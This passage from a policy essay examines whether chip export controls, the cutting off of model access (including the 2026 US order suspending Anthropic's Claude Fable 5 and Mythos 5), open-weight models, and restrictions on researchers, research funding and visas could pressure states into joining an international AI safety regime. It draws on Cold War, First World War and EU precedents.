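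| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns | ASML | Netherlands |

A country that lost access to these companies would need many years to replace them. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. It then steers the light with mirrors that the German company Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. ASML took about two decades to turn the idea into a product, and no other company sells EUV machines.

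Chips are also easy to identify and count, and buyers have to keep coming back for newer ones.

Much of this leverage belongs to the United States. It claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, and its controls on advanced chips still apply worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In principle, a regime could press the United States by withholding ASML's Dutch-made chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips. But ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan relies on American protection, so neither the Dutch nor the Taiwanese government is likely to try.

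### Four years of controls on China

The first American rule, in October 2022, restricted both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China. They calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them within the rule. A year later the United States restricted those chips too by limiting processing power itself, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of chipmaking machines in 2023, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its restrictions.

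The Trump administration then began to trade the controls for money. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would allow them again. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200 if the government received 25%. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

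Under a January 2026 rule, BIS, the American export-control agency, reviews each application to sell chips of the H200's class to China on its merits, instead of presuming that it will refuse a licence. Exporters must certify that the sale won't make American customers wait longer for chips (Federal Register, 2026). The United States didn't ask the Chinese government for anything related to AI safety, and a Chinese developer could buy H200s without testing any models.

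Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Chips may therefore be a weaker reward for China than a regime's planners expect, because a government that wants its own chip industry may prefer that its companies face a temporary shortage.

The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, and BIS (2026) said a new rule would stop this. Chip sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision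 of its calculations. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary judged these countries to pose a higher than normal risk of chips being passed on elsewhere.

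### Has denial worked?

China has had to do without a great deal of computing power. A December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2% in 2027. Huawei's output was growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

The main reason is manufacturing. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories print each fine layer in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. They are also short of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei partly compensates by wiring together more of its weaker chips, which uses more electricity. Some of its early supply came from abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million chip components for Huawei, ordered through an intermediary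 that hid the real customer.

China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Smuggling offsets part of China's chip shortage. The Center for a New American Security, another American think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's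 chips were being smuggled, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts. American officials are also looking into Megaspeed, a company that reportedly arranged $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia. Johnson writes that some of those chips may have gone to China.

Enforcement tends to shift chip smuggling to other countries. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. It predicted that controls in Southeast Asia would push smugglers towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. The November 2026 rule's inclusion of Brazil is consistent with that prediction.

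Denying chips has had a much smaller effect on how good China's best models are. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can compare them with American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, so almost two more years of controls hadn't widened the gap by this measure.

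Other measures give a larger gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of task each could complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and found a lag of six to seven months in hacking, which might matter most to a safety regime. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to general ability. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies haven't released.

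The controls may have worked even though the gap is small, because without them China might have had no gap at all. The founder of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* similarly observed that an earlier Moonshot model competed with the leading American ones on far fewer resources. Chinese companies can also save computing power by training on the answers of American models, a method called distillation.

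A shortage of chips probably limits how many people and AI agents China can serve more than it limits the quality of China's best model. That capacity matters for economic and military power. But a regime trying to keep dangerous abilities from a holdout would have gained only a few months from the shortage, unless it also controlled distillation and the release of weights.

### Chips in return for security rules

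The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the closest the United States came to a general offer of chips for good conduct. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Everyone else could buy them within limits.

Each middle country could receive up to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, and could double this limit by signing an agreement with Washington. A company could buy up to about 1,700 a year without a licence. Cloud companies could exceed the country limit if they met strict security standards and reported on their operations. American cloud companies also had to keep most of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% of it in any one middle country.

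Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the purpose as giving access to buyers that would accept "safety and security mitigations". In practice, the conditions were mostly about security. They were meant to stop thieves from stealing weights and buyers from passing chips to China, not to make companies test their models.

The rule still had much of what a safety regime would need, including a published limit, a higher limit for governments that signed, and reports from data centres. But as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, although a middle-tier country could bargain for more chips, the rule contained no mention of moving up to the favoured group. India, Israel and Poland were among the friendly countries left out, and several of them complained. To attract members, a regime would have to publish what a country must do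 to join.

Nobody found out whether the offer would work. The rule's main provisions would have applied from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce them, and it formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision not to enforce the rule partly to protests from industry and American allies.

### What the Gulf states and others promised

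The administration preferred separate deals. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that dozens of such deals would overwhelm the officials involved, and that Washington might give up valuable technology for minor concessions. The table shows what the main buyers promised publicly and how well anyone could check those promises.

| Buyer | What it could get | What it promised | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
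| G42, an Emirati AI company, 2024 | A $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, with access to its technology | To remove Chinese equipment, and to follow security and responsible-use rules | Inspecting equipment is easy. The text of the rules is secret |
| United Arab Emirates, 2025 | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Reuters | To invest in American data centres and prevent diversion | Investment can be counted. Diversion needs repeated inspections |
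| Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, 2025 | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at first | To meet security and reporting conditions, and not to buy from Huawei | The same inspections, plus purchasing records |

These promises seem to have had some effect. G42 had worked closely with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and the prospect of American chips and investment led it to change suppliers. A wealthy state that depends on imported chips will apparently accept intrusive conditions to get them.

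Inspectors can count chips in a building and compare serial numbers with sales records. They will find it much harder to learn who is using those chips over the internet, which is one reason Washington wrote the November 2026 rule on remote access. Inspectors would need to see records of the computing work itself to know whether someone had trained a dangerous model, and none of the published terms provides for this.

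Almost all the known promises were about money or about keeping technology from China. Microsoft's deal with G42 comes closest to an exception, because Microsoft said it covered the responsible development and use of AI. G42 also signed voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and later published its own plan for testing dangerous models. But no public document or known licence condition makes G42's chip deliveries depend on that plan.

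The UAE later signed the September 2026 appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models. There is no sign that Washington asked it to. The UAE might therefore accept a safety condition fairly readily if the United States attached one to its chips.

Washington hasn't always rewarded cooperation, which could make the next buyer more wary. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips, as Washington had wanted. Sixteen months later it was on the list of countries whose buyers need an American licence. Singapore joined the list within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, the Pax Silica text on protecting sensitive AI technology. The Commerce Department may have had good evidence of smuggling in both places, but a government deciding whether to make a promise to a safety regime would want to know that keeping the promise would protect it from new restrictions.

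### Cutting off a model

On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order.

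Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The two products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed for a smaller group of users.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. It said the method it had seen revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns for the export controls, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

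The government eased the controls in two steps. A letter of 26 June let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June the government dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Fable 5 returned with extra filters against jailbreaks, while Mythos 5 returned only to approved users. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the government.

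A control on models won safety commitments in less than three weeks, which chip controls hadn't done in almost four years. But the commitments came from an American company that had lost all sales of its newest products and had to obey American law. Washington asked no foreign government for anything, so the episode can't show whether one would have agreed.

It does show how friendly governments react when they lose access without warning. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* says the order reportedly cut off even America's closest intelligence partners and Britain's AI Security Institute. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying it was never a good idea to have only one option. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called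 for Europe to have its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). More than 100 American and allied security experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the order.

The European Union had started a programme to reduce its reliance on foreign technology earlier that month, before the order. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* describes the order as strengthening existing ambitions for independence. Still, Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that it confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". In July, the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

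A regime could use access to models more gently by offering current and new members early access to the best ones, to help defend their computer networks. It would have to publish the conditions for access first. It would also have to exempt safety testers from them, because a regime that locked out Britain's AI Security Institute would lose one of the few bodies able to check a frontier model.

### Why open weights weaken the lever

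Members can cut off a holdout's access to a closed model in an afternoon, but they can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. A state that lost Claude or GPT in December 2026 could download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day and be about three months behind on Raschka's measure, which would be an inconvenience for most government offices and companies.

American export law has never done much to restrict open-weight models. BIS limited the diffusion rule's control on weights to certain advanced closed models, and the November 2026 repeal removed even that. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban also wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China.

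Withholding AI still gives some leverage. Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, which suggests that closed models keep more of an advantage in the most dangerous skills, where a government might give the most for access. A state also needs chips to run the models it downloads. Amazon's open model, Ergo, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would nearly fill the memory of a server with eight H200s, and a ministry with thousands of users would need many such servers. Cutting off both chips and models would therefore hurt a small state much more than cutting off models alone.

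China's position matters more than America's. As long as Chinese companies give away models close to the frontier, any state that stays out of the regime has a free substitute for members' models. If China joined and its companies stopped publishing the weights of their most capable models, losing access to members' models would become a serious penalty within about a year, as the free models fell further behind.

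### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies ran a similar system against the Soviet bloc. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work around 1950 and closed in 1994. Its members, eventually 17 countries, agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. They had no treaty, and any member could block another's request for an exception to allow a sale.

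COCOM probably slowed the Soviet Union down, especially in computing. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines, and their computers stayed years behind. Central planning would have held the industry back anyway, so nobody can say how much of the lag the export controls caused. Some companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the case became public only in 1987.

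COCOM's members didn't expect export controls to change Soviet policy, and there is little sign that they did. The members had more success with countries that wanted to buy. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and never joined COCOM, but in the 1980s they tightened their own controls to keep their supply of American technology. After communist rule ended, Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia accepted checks on how they used sensitive imports in return for easier access. In 1992 COCOM took Hungary off its list of targets.

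American chip policy has followed the same pattern. It has slowed China without changing what Beijing wants, while countries that depend on American supplies have promised not to pass them on. These promises are easier to get than the ones a safety regime would need, because the buyer gives up only resales that were worth little to it. A safety regime would also have to restrict how buyers use the chips at home. Austria could keep every promise it made to Washington and still use its computers however it liked.

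COCOM also had an easier target in one respect, because the Soviet Union bought little from the West and COCOM's members had limited business to lose. China, by contrast, was one of Nvidia's largest markets before the controls, and American companies have lobbied hard to get it back.

### Has Washington kept its bargaining power or spent it?

Supporters of the controls think these still withhold something China badly wants. Chinese officials reportedly asked the United States in August 2025 to ease its limits on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. They would probably not have asked if Chinese factories could make enough. If Huawei does fall further behind Nvidia through 2027, an offer of chips should remain valuable for at least that long.

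China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, years before the first AI chip rule. Critics say the controls pushed it to build its own industry, and the controls probably did strengthen that policy by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips when Nvidia's were better. Beijing set up a new $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and has told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Judging by how Beijing treated the H20, reopening sales wouldn't reverse the policy.

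The other criticism is that Washington has been trading away its leverage. It allowed sales of the H20 and H200 in return for a share of the revenue, and in November 2025 it suspended one extension of its blacklist for a year as part of a truce that also eased China's limits on rare earths. This criticism seems more damaging for a safety regime, because China's government has less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for chips once Chinese companies can get them by paying a fee. Each reversal also gives Beijing reason to think it may get the controls eased by waiting or by threatening to retaliate.

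The evidence on denial favours its supporters, at least for chips, but Washington hasn't tried to trade that advantage for safety. It could do so through its existing rules on selling H200s to China. Exporters must already certify a list of conditions before a sale, and Washington could add the condition that the buyer lets an independent body test its most capable models before release. Moonshot or Alibaba might accept that for enough chips, if Beijing allowed it. Beijing would be more likely to allow it if American developers had to pass the same tests.

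## Would losing researchers and research partners make a state join?

A regime could also put pressure on a holdout through the holdout's scientists and engineers. Members decide which researchers they admit, whom their laboratories may hire and which universities share their research money, though they can't order a researcher to leave a holdout.

### How the pressure would work

If the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan formed a regime, they might let AI researchers from member countries work anywhere in the group, pay for joint projects, and refuse both to anyone from a state that stayed out. That state's universities and companies would lose people who moved abroad, or lose contact with the best work elsewhere, and would then press their government to join.

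The first difficulty is that members can't both recruit a holdout state's researchers and keep them out. Recruiting them means admitting them, and some will later take what they have learned home. But if members refuse to admit them, more will stay and work for the holdout. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 it took away his security clearance because it suspected him of communist ties. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

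Members may not keep foreign students and researchers out for long either, because their own universities and companies want to recruit them. In May 2025 the American secretary of state said the United States would revoke the visas of many Chinese students. Two weeks later President Trump said they could stay, as part of a trade truce, and in August he talked of admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

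Lobbying may also fail. The researchers who would gain most from membership are often the first to emigrate, and they have less influence at home once they leave. Those who remain may be benefiting from their government's own AI programme. Chinese universities also can't campaign openly against government policy the way British and Swiss universities can.

### Where AI researchers train and work

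The United States has far more AI researchers than any other country for which comparable figures exist. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), counts people who have produced AI research, datasets or models, but leaves out China. The table's last column shows arrivals minus departures, apparently as monthly averages.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow per month, 2025 |
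|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +2.6 |

America's net inflow has fallen by more than 90% from its 2022 peak of about 325 people a month. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States dropped by 80% in the last year alone.

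These movements are small compared with the number of people who stay. India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), yet its net loss in 2025 was only about 200 people, or 0.4% of its total. The count probably misses many students who leave before publishing. But even if members admitted twice as many Indian researchers, or none, the size of India's AI workforce would take years to change much.

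China matters more to a safety regime, and two studies of its researchers seem at first to disagree. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. All had papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

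For the other study, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution looked up the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 they could trace, 145 had never worked or studied outside China. Eighty had been at an American institution, and most of those had since returned to China.

The two results are compatible because one study started with people in America and the other with people at a Chinese company. Together they suggest that China can staff a leading laboratory mainly with people it trained, while the United States still keeps most of the Chinese researchers who settle there. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that these researchers remained important to American companies and universities despite the crackdown on immigration.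 A regime that made the United States exclude Chinese researchers might therefore hurt the United States more than China.

Simon (2026) makes this argument in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. US policymakers usually ask whether American universities trained China's talent. Simon says they should also ask what America gained by keeping so many of China's best students.

Fewer Chinese researchers may be coming to the United States. In 2019, 56% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were at American institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. By 2022, the share of all NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions had more than doubled to 28%, compared with 42% at American ones. Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese researchers now stay at home, partly because they can do frontier work there. Chinese companies also recruit abroad. Ant Group and the video company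 Kuaishou had stands at the 2025 conference, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

Averages can also hide the moves that matter most, because one founder's move may do more for a country's AI than hundreds of ordinary ones. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went back, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro.

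### How governments already steer researchers

The American and Chinese governments have both changed their rules since 2025, though neither did so to promote AI safety. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, if the worker was outside the United States. The order was initially set to last one year. Later guidance exempted students already in the country who switched to an H-1B. Indians receive about 70% of H-1B visas.

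A leading AI company can easily afford the $100,000 visa fee for a researcher it badly wants, and the most distinguished researchers can use a different visa. The fee is a bigger obstacle for start-ups and universities. It was introduced too late in 2025 to explain much of that year's fall in arrivals, and the net inflow had been shrinking since 2022.

China introduced its K visa in October 2025. Young science and technology graduates can apply for it without a job offer or an invitation from a Chinese employer. The visa might attract some people deterred by the American visa fee, but few foreigners currently work in China's leading AI laboratories.

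Beijing has put more effort into stopping its own experts from leaving. Early in 2025 officials warned leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, but there was no formal ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The controls then became stricter:

- By May 2026, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, as Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking researchers to hand over their passports.
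- From July, new investment rules restricted sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.
- From 15 September, border rules let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they had broken technology export rules in a way that endangered industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that officials said ordinary travellers had nothing to fear.
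- Later that month, some AI and chip executives learned that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources for the travel approvals, so their exact reach is uncertain, but Beijing is clearly trying to keep its AI experts from leaving. It seems to worry much more about losing them than about other countries refusing to admit them. If a regime penalized China by banning visas for its AI researchers, it would help Beijing keep them at home. Offering them permanent residence and a good laboratory would worry Beijing more, but its travel controls make such an offer hard to accept. Bloomberg suggests that the controls could lead ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before the authorities consider them important.

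### The boycott after the First World War

The best evidence on the effects of scientific isolation comes from the years after 1914. The war cut off scientists in Germany, Austria and their allies from colleagues in Britain, France and later the United States. After the fighting ended, Allied scientists continued the separation. They were angry about the Manifesto of the 93, in which leading German intellectuals had defended the invasion of Belgium. Most of the signatories had refused to retract it.

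The Allies founded the International Research Council, whose rules excluded the defeated countries. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2017) reports that German scientists were banned from every international conference in 1919, about 60% of them in 1921 and half in 1925. The International Congress of Mathematicians met without Germans in 1920 and 1924. Journals also took longer to arrive. A German chemistry journal took 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 100 in the early 1920s.

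Iaria and colleagues used publication records to measure the damage. They sorted each paper's references by the origin of the cited work and found that the share going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. References to older enemy research did not fall in the same way. Scientists had probably stopped seeing new work from abroad, since a political refusal to cite the enemy would have reduced references to older papers too.

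They then compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp with scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work more than American biologists had. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied heavily on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The declines were largest among the most productive scientists.

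The results held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for deaths in the war and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But the study can't show how much of the lost output was due to the boycott and how much to the war before it. The biochemists in the example were on the side that imposed the boycott, so exclusion harmed that side too.

Germany's response gives less reason to think that exclusion will make a state join. In June 1926 the Council ended the ban and invited Germany to join, but the German academies declined. Some German mathematicians also urged colleagues to stay away from the 1928 congress in Bologna, partly because its programme included a visit to a region that Italy had taken from Austria, according to the University of Seville's *Mathematics knows no other homeland than the realm of culture*. Many Germans went anyway, and their delegation was the largest after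 Italy's.

The boycott of German scientists was a poor test of coercion, because the Allies weren't offering membership in return for a change of policy. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013) concludes that they wanted to stop German science from regaining its old dominance. An AI regime could make its conditions for membership clearer. But German institutions had much to gain by returning in 1926 and still refused, so years of humiliation can make membership harder to accept even when nothing is asked in return.

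In *Threats to scientific progress, past and present*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger warn that an American boycott of Chinese researchers could also hold back science. The comparison is limited because a researcher in Shanghai can now read a new paper within minutes, so a modern boycott would mainly cut off conversations, joint projects and jobs. Those are still valuable in AI, where the leading American companies keep many of their methods secret. Chinese companies publish more about their methods, and American researchers would lose some of their exchange with Chinese researchers.

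### Exclusion from European research money

More recently, the European Union has used access to its research programmes in disputes with Switzerland, Britain and Hungary. Its current programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of over €90 billion for 2021 to 2027. Countries outside the EU can pay to take part on almost the same terms as members.

Switzerland gave way most clearly. In February 2014 its voters narrowly backed limits on immigration, and the government then said it couldn't extend free movement of workers to Croatia, which had just joined the EU. The EU suspended talks on Swiss access to its research programme. Later that year it agreed to partial access, which would become full in 2017 if Switzerland accepted free movement with Croatia and would otherwise end. In December 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a law that gave local jobseekers some advantages but set no immigration quotas.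 The government ratified the agreement extending free movement to Croatia, and Switzerland regained full access in January 2017.

Swiss universities had lobbied hard for this, much as the mechanism predicts. The fixed deadline probably helped them. But Switzerland could also have lost several trade agreements with the EU by limiting immigration, and those agreements were worth far more than research grants.

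The second Swiss exclusion took longer to resolve. In May 2021 the government abandoned talks on a broad treaty with the EU, which then shut Switzerland out of most of Horizon Europe. Swiss researchers could still join many projects with Swiss government money, but they couldn't lead them or compete for the EU's most prestigious individual grants. Switzerland held out for about three years before the two sides reopened negotiations in March 2024. In November 2025 they signed a research agreement that restored access from the start of that year. Research was only one part of a much larger bargain over trade and migration.

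Britain's absence from Horizon Europe also ended as part of a wider settlement. The 2020 trade agreement provided for British membership, but the EU withheld it during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. In 2022 the EU told British winners of its individual grants to move to an EU institution or lose the money. Most stayed, because the British government had promised to replace the funding. Britain and the EU settled the dispute in February 2023, and Britain rejoined the programme in January 2024.

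British scientists wanted that settlement, but there is little sign that they caused it. A new prime minister wanted better relations with Europe, and an agreement was needed for political reasons in Northern Ireland. After the settlement, the prime minister spent six months bargaining over the price of Horizon membership, so his government probably did not see exclusion from the programme as an emergency.

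Hungary shows that losing research grants may not be enough to make a government comply when the demand threatens its hold on power. Viktor Orbán's government had transferred most of the country's universities to foundations whose boards included ministers and political allies. In December 2022, the EU barred those foundations and their universities from new Horizon research and student exchange grants because of conflicts of interest. Several ministers soon resigned from the boards. The EU also wanted shorter terms for board members and a waiting period before politicians could join, and in December 2024 it rejected a new Hungarian law as inadequate. Hungary meanwhile set up its own funds for research partnerships and study abroad. More than three years after the ban began, the government still hadn't met the EU's conditions.

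In all three countries the government used its own money to offset some of the loss. A rich state that refused to join could do the same for its AI researchers, although their foreign colleagues would be harder to replace than their grants. Britain and Switzerland also wanted close relations with Europe, and the rules at stake did not threaten their security. Exclusion from joint research might persuade a friendly government to accept AI safety tests, but it is unlikely to make one abandon a frontier programme.

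### The rule on American staff in Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 the United States applied pressure through people more directly. As well as restricting chips, it required "US persons" to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents, even when they work abroad and handle no American goods.

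Within days, American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Dozens of senior executives at Chinese chip companies held American passports, so they had to choose between leaving their jobs and risking legal penalties. Some left, but Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, eventually took Chinese citizenship instead.

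A visa ban could not have acted so fast, because it takes effect only as people apply. But Washington asked Beijing for nothing in return for lifting the rule, so the rule succeeded in denying help to Chinese factories rather than in winning concessions. It also didn't cover engineers who weren't American. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build China's prototype EUV machine, and that recruiters had offered such engineers signing bonuses of $420,000 or more. An AI regime with many members could close part of this gap if each member applied the same rule to its own citizens.

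### Visa-free travel in return for reforms

The European Union has had better results offering travel as a reward. It gives a neighbouring country a list of reforms, checks progress and lets the country's citizens visit without visas once the reforms are complete. The lists cover secure passports and border control, but also corruption and discrimination.

Governments have passed unpopular laws to get visa-free travel to the EU. In November 2015, after several failed votes, Ukraine's parliament banned workplace discrimination against gay people because the EU required it. Ukrainians gained visa-free travel in 2017. The EU required Kosovo to settle its border with Montenegro. Kosovo's opposition released tear gas in parliament to stop the border agreement, but parliament ratified it in 2018, and visa-free travel began in January 2024.

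Kosovo's experience shows one weakness of the method. Several EU governments delayed its reward for years after it had met the conditions, because they were still worried about migration. If an AI regime treated an early joiner like this, the next state would be harder to persuade.

In 2016 the EU offered Turkey visa-free travel as part of a deal on refugees, but wanted it to narrow its anti-terrorism law. Turkey refused to make this change to its security policy, and its citizens still needed visas years later. Many of the countries that did accept reforms in exchange for visa-free travel also hoped to join the EU, which may have mattered more to them.

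A travel offer works politically because millions of voters can use it. A special visa for AI researchers would benefit only a few thousand people, many of whom would use it to leave. To win over a country such as India, a regime would do better to offer visas to students and other skilled workers as well. India has long asked its trading partners for easier work visas, so its government could present such a deal as a success. But member states would have to persuade their own voters to accept the immigration.

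### If safety rules drive researchers out

Researchers could also leave member states. If members banned some kinds of AI research, people who wanted to continue it might move to a country outside the regime. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. MIRI therefore fears that even a few departures could greatly strengthen a non-member's programme. Members would lose talented people and face a more dangerous rival, which could make other governments reluctant to join.

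MIRI's main remedy is a duty not to assist banned research. It would be illegal for citizens of member countries to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise help such research wherever they live, so a researcher couldn't escape the rules by moving abroad. Members would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting the most worrying countries.

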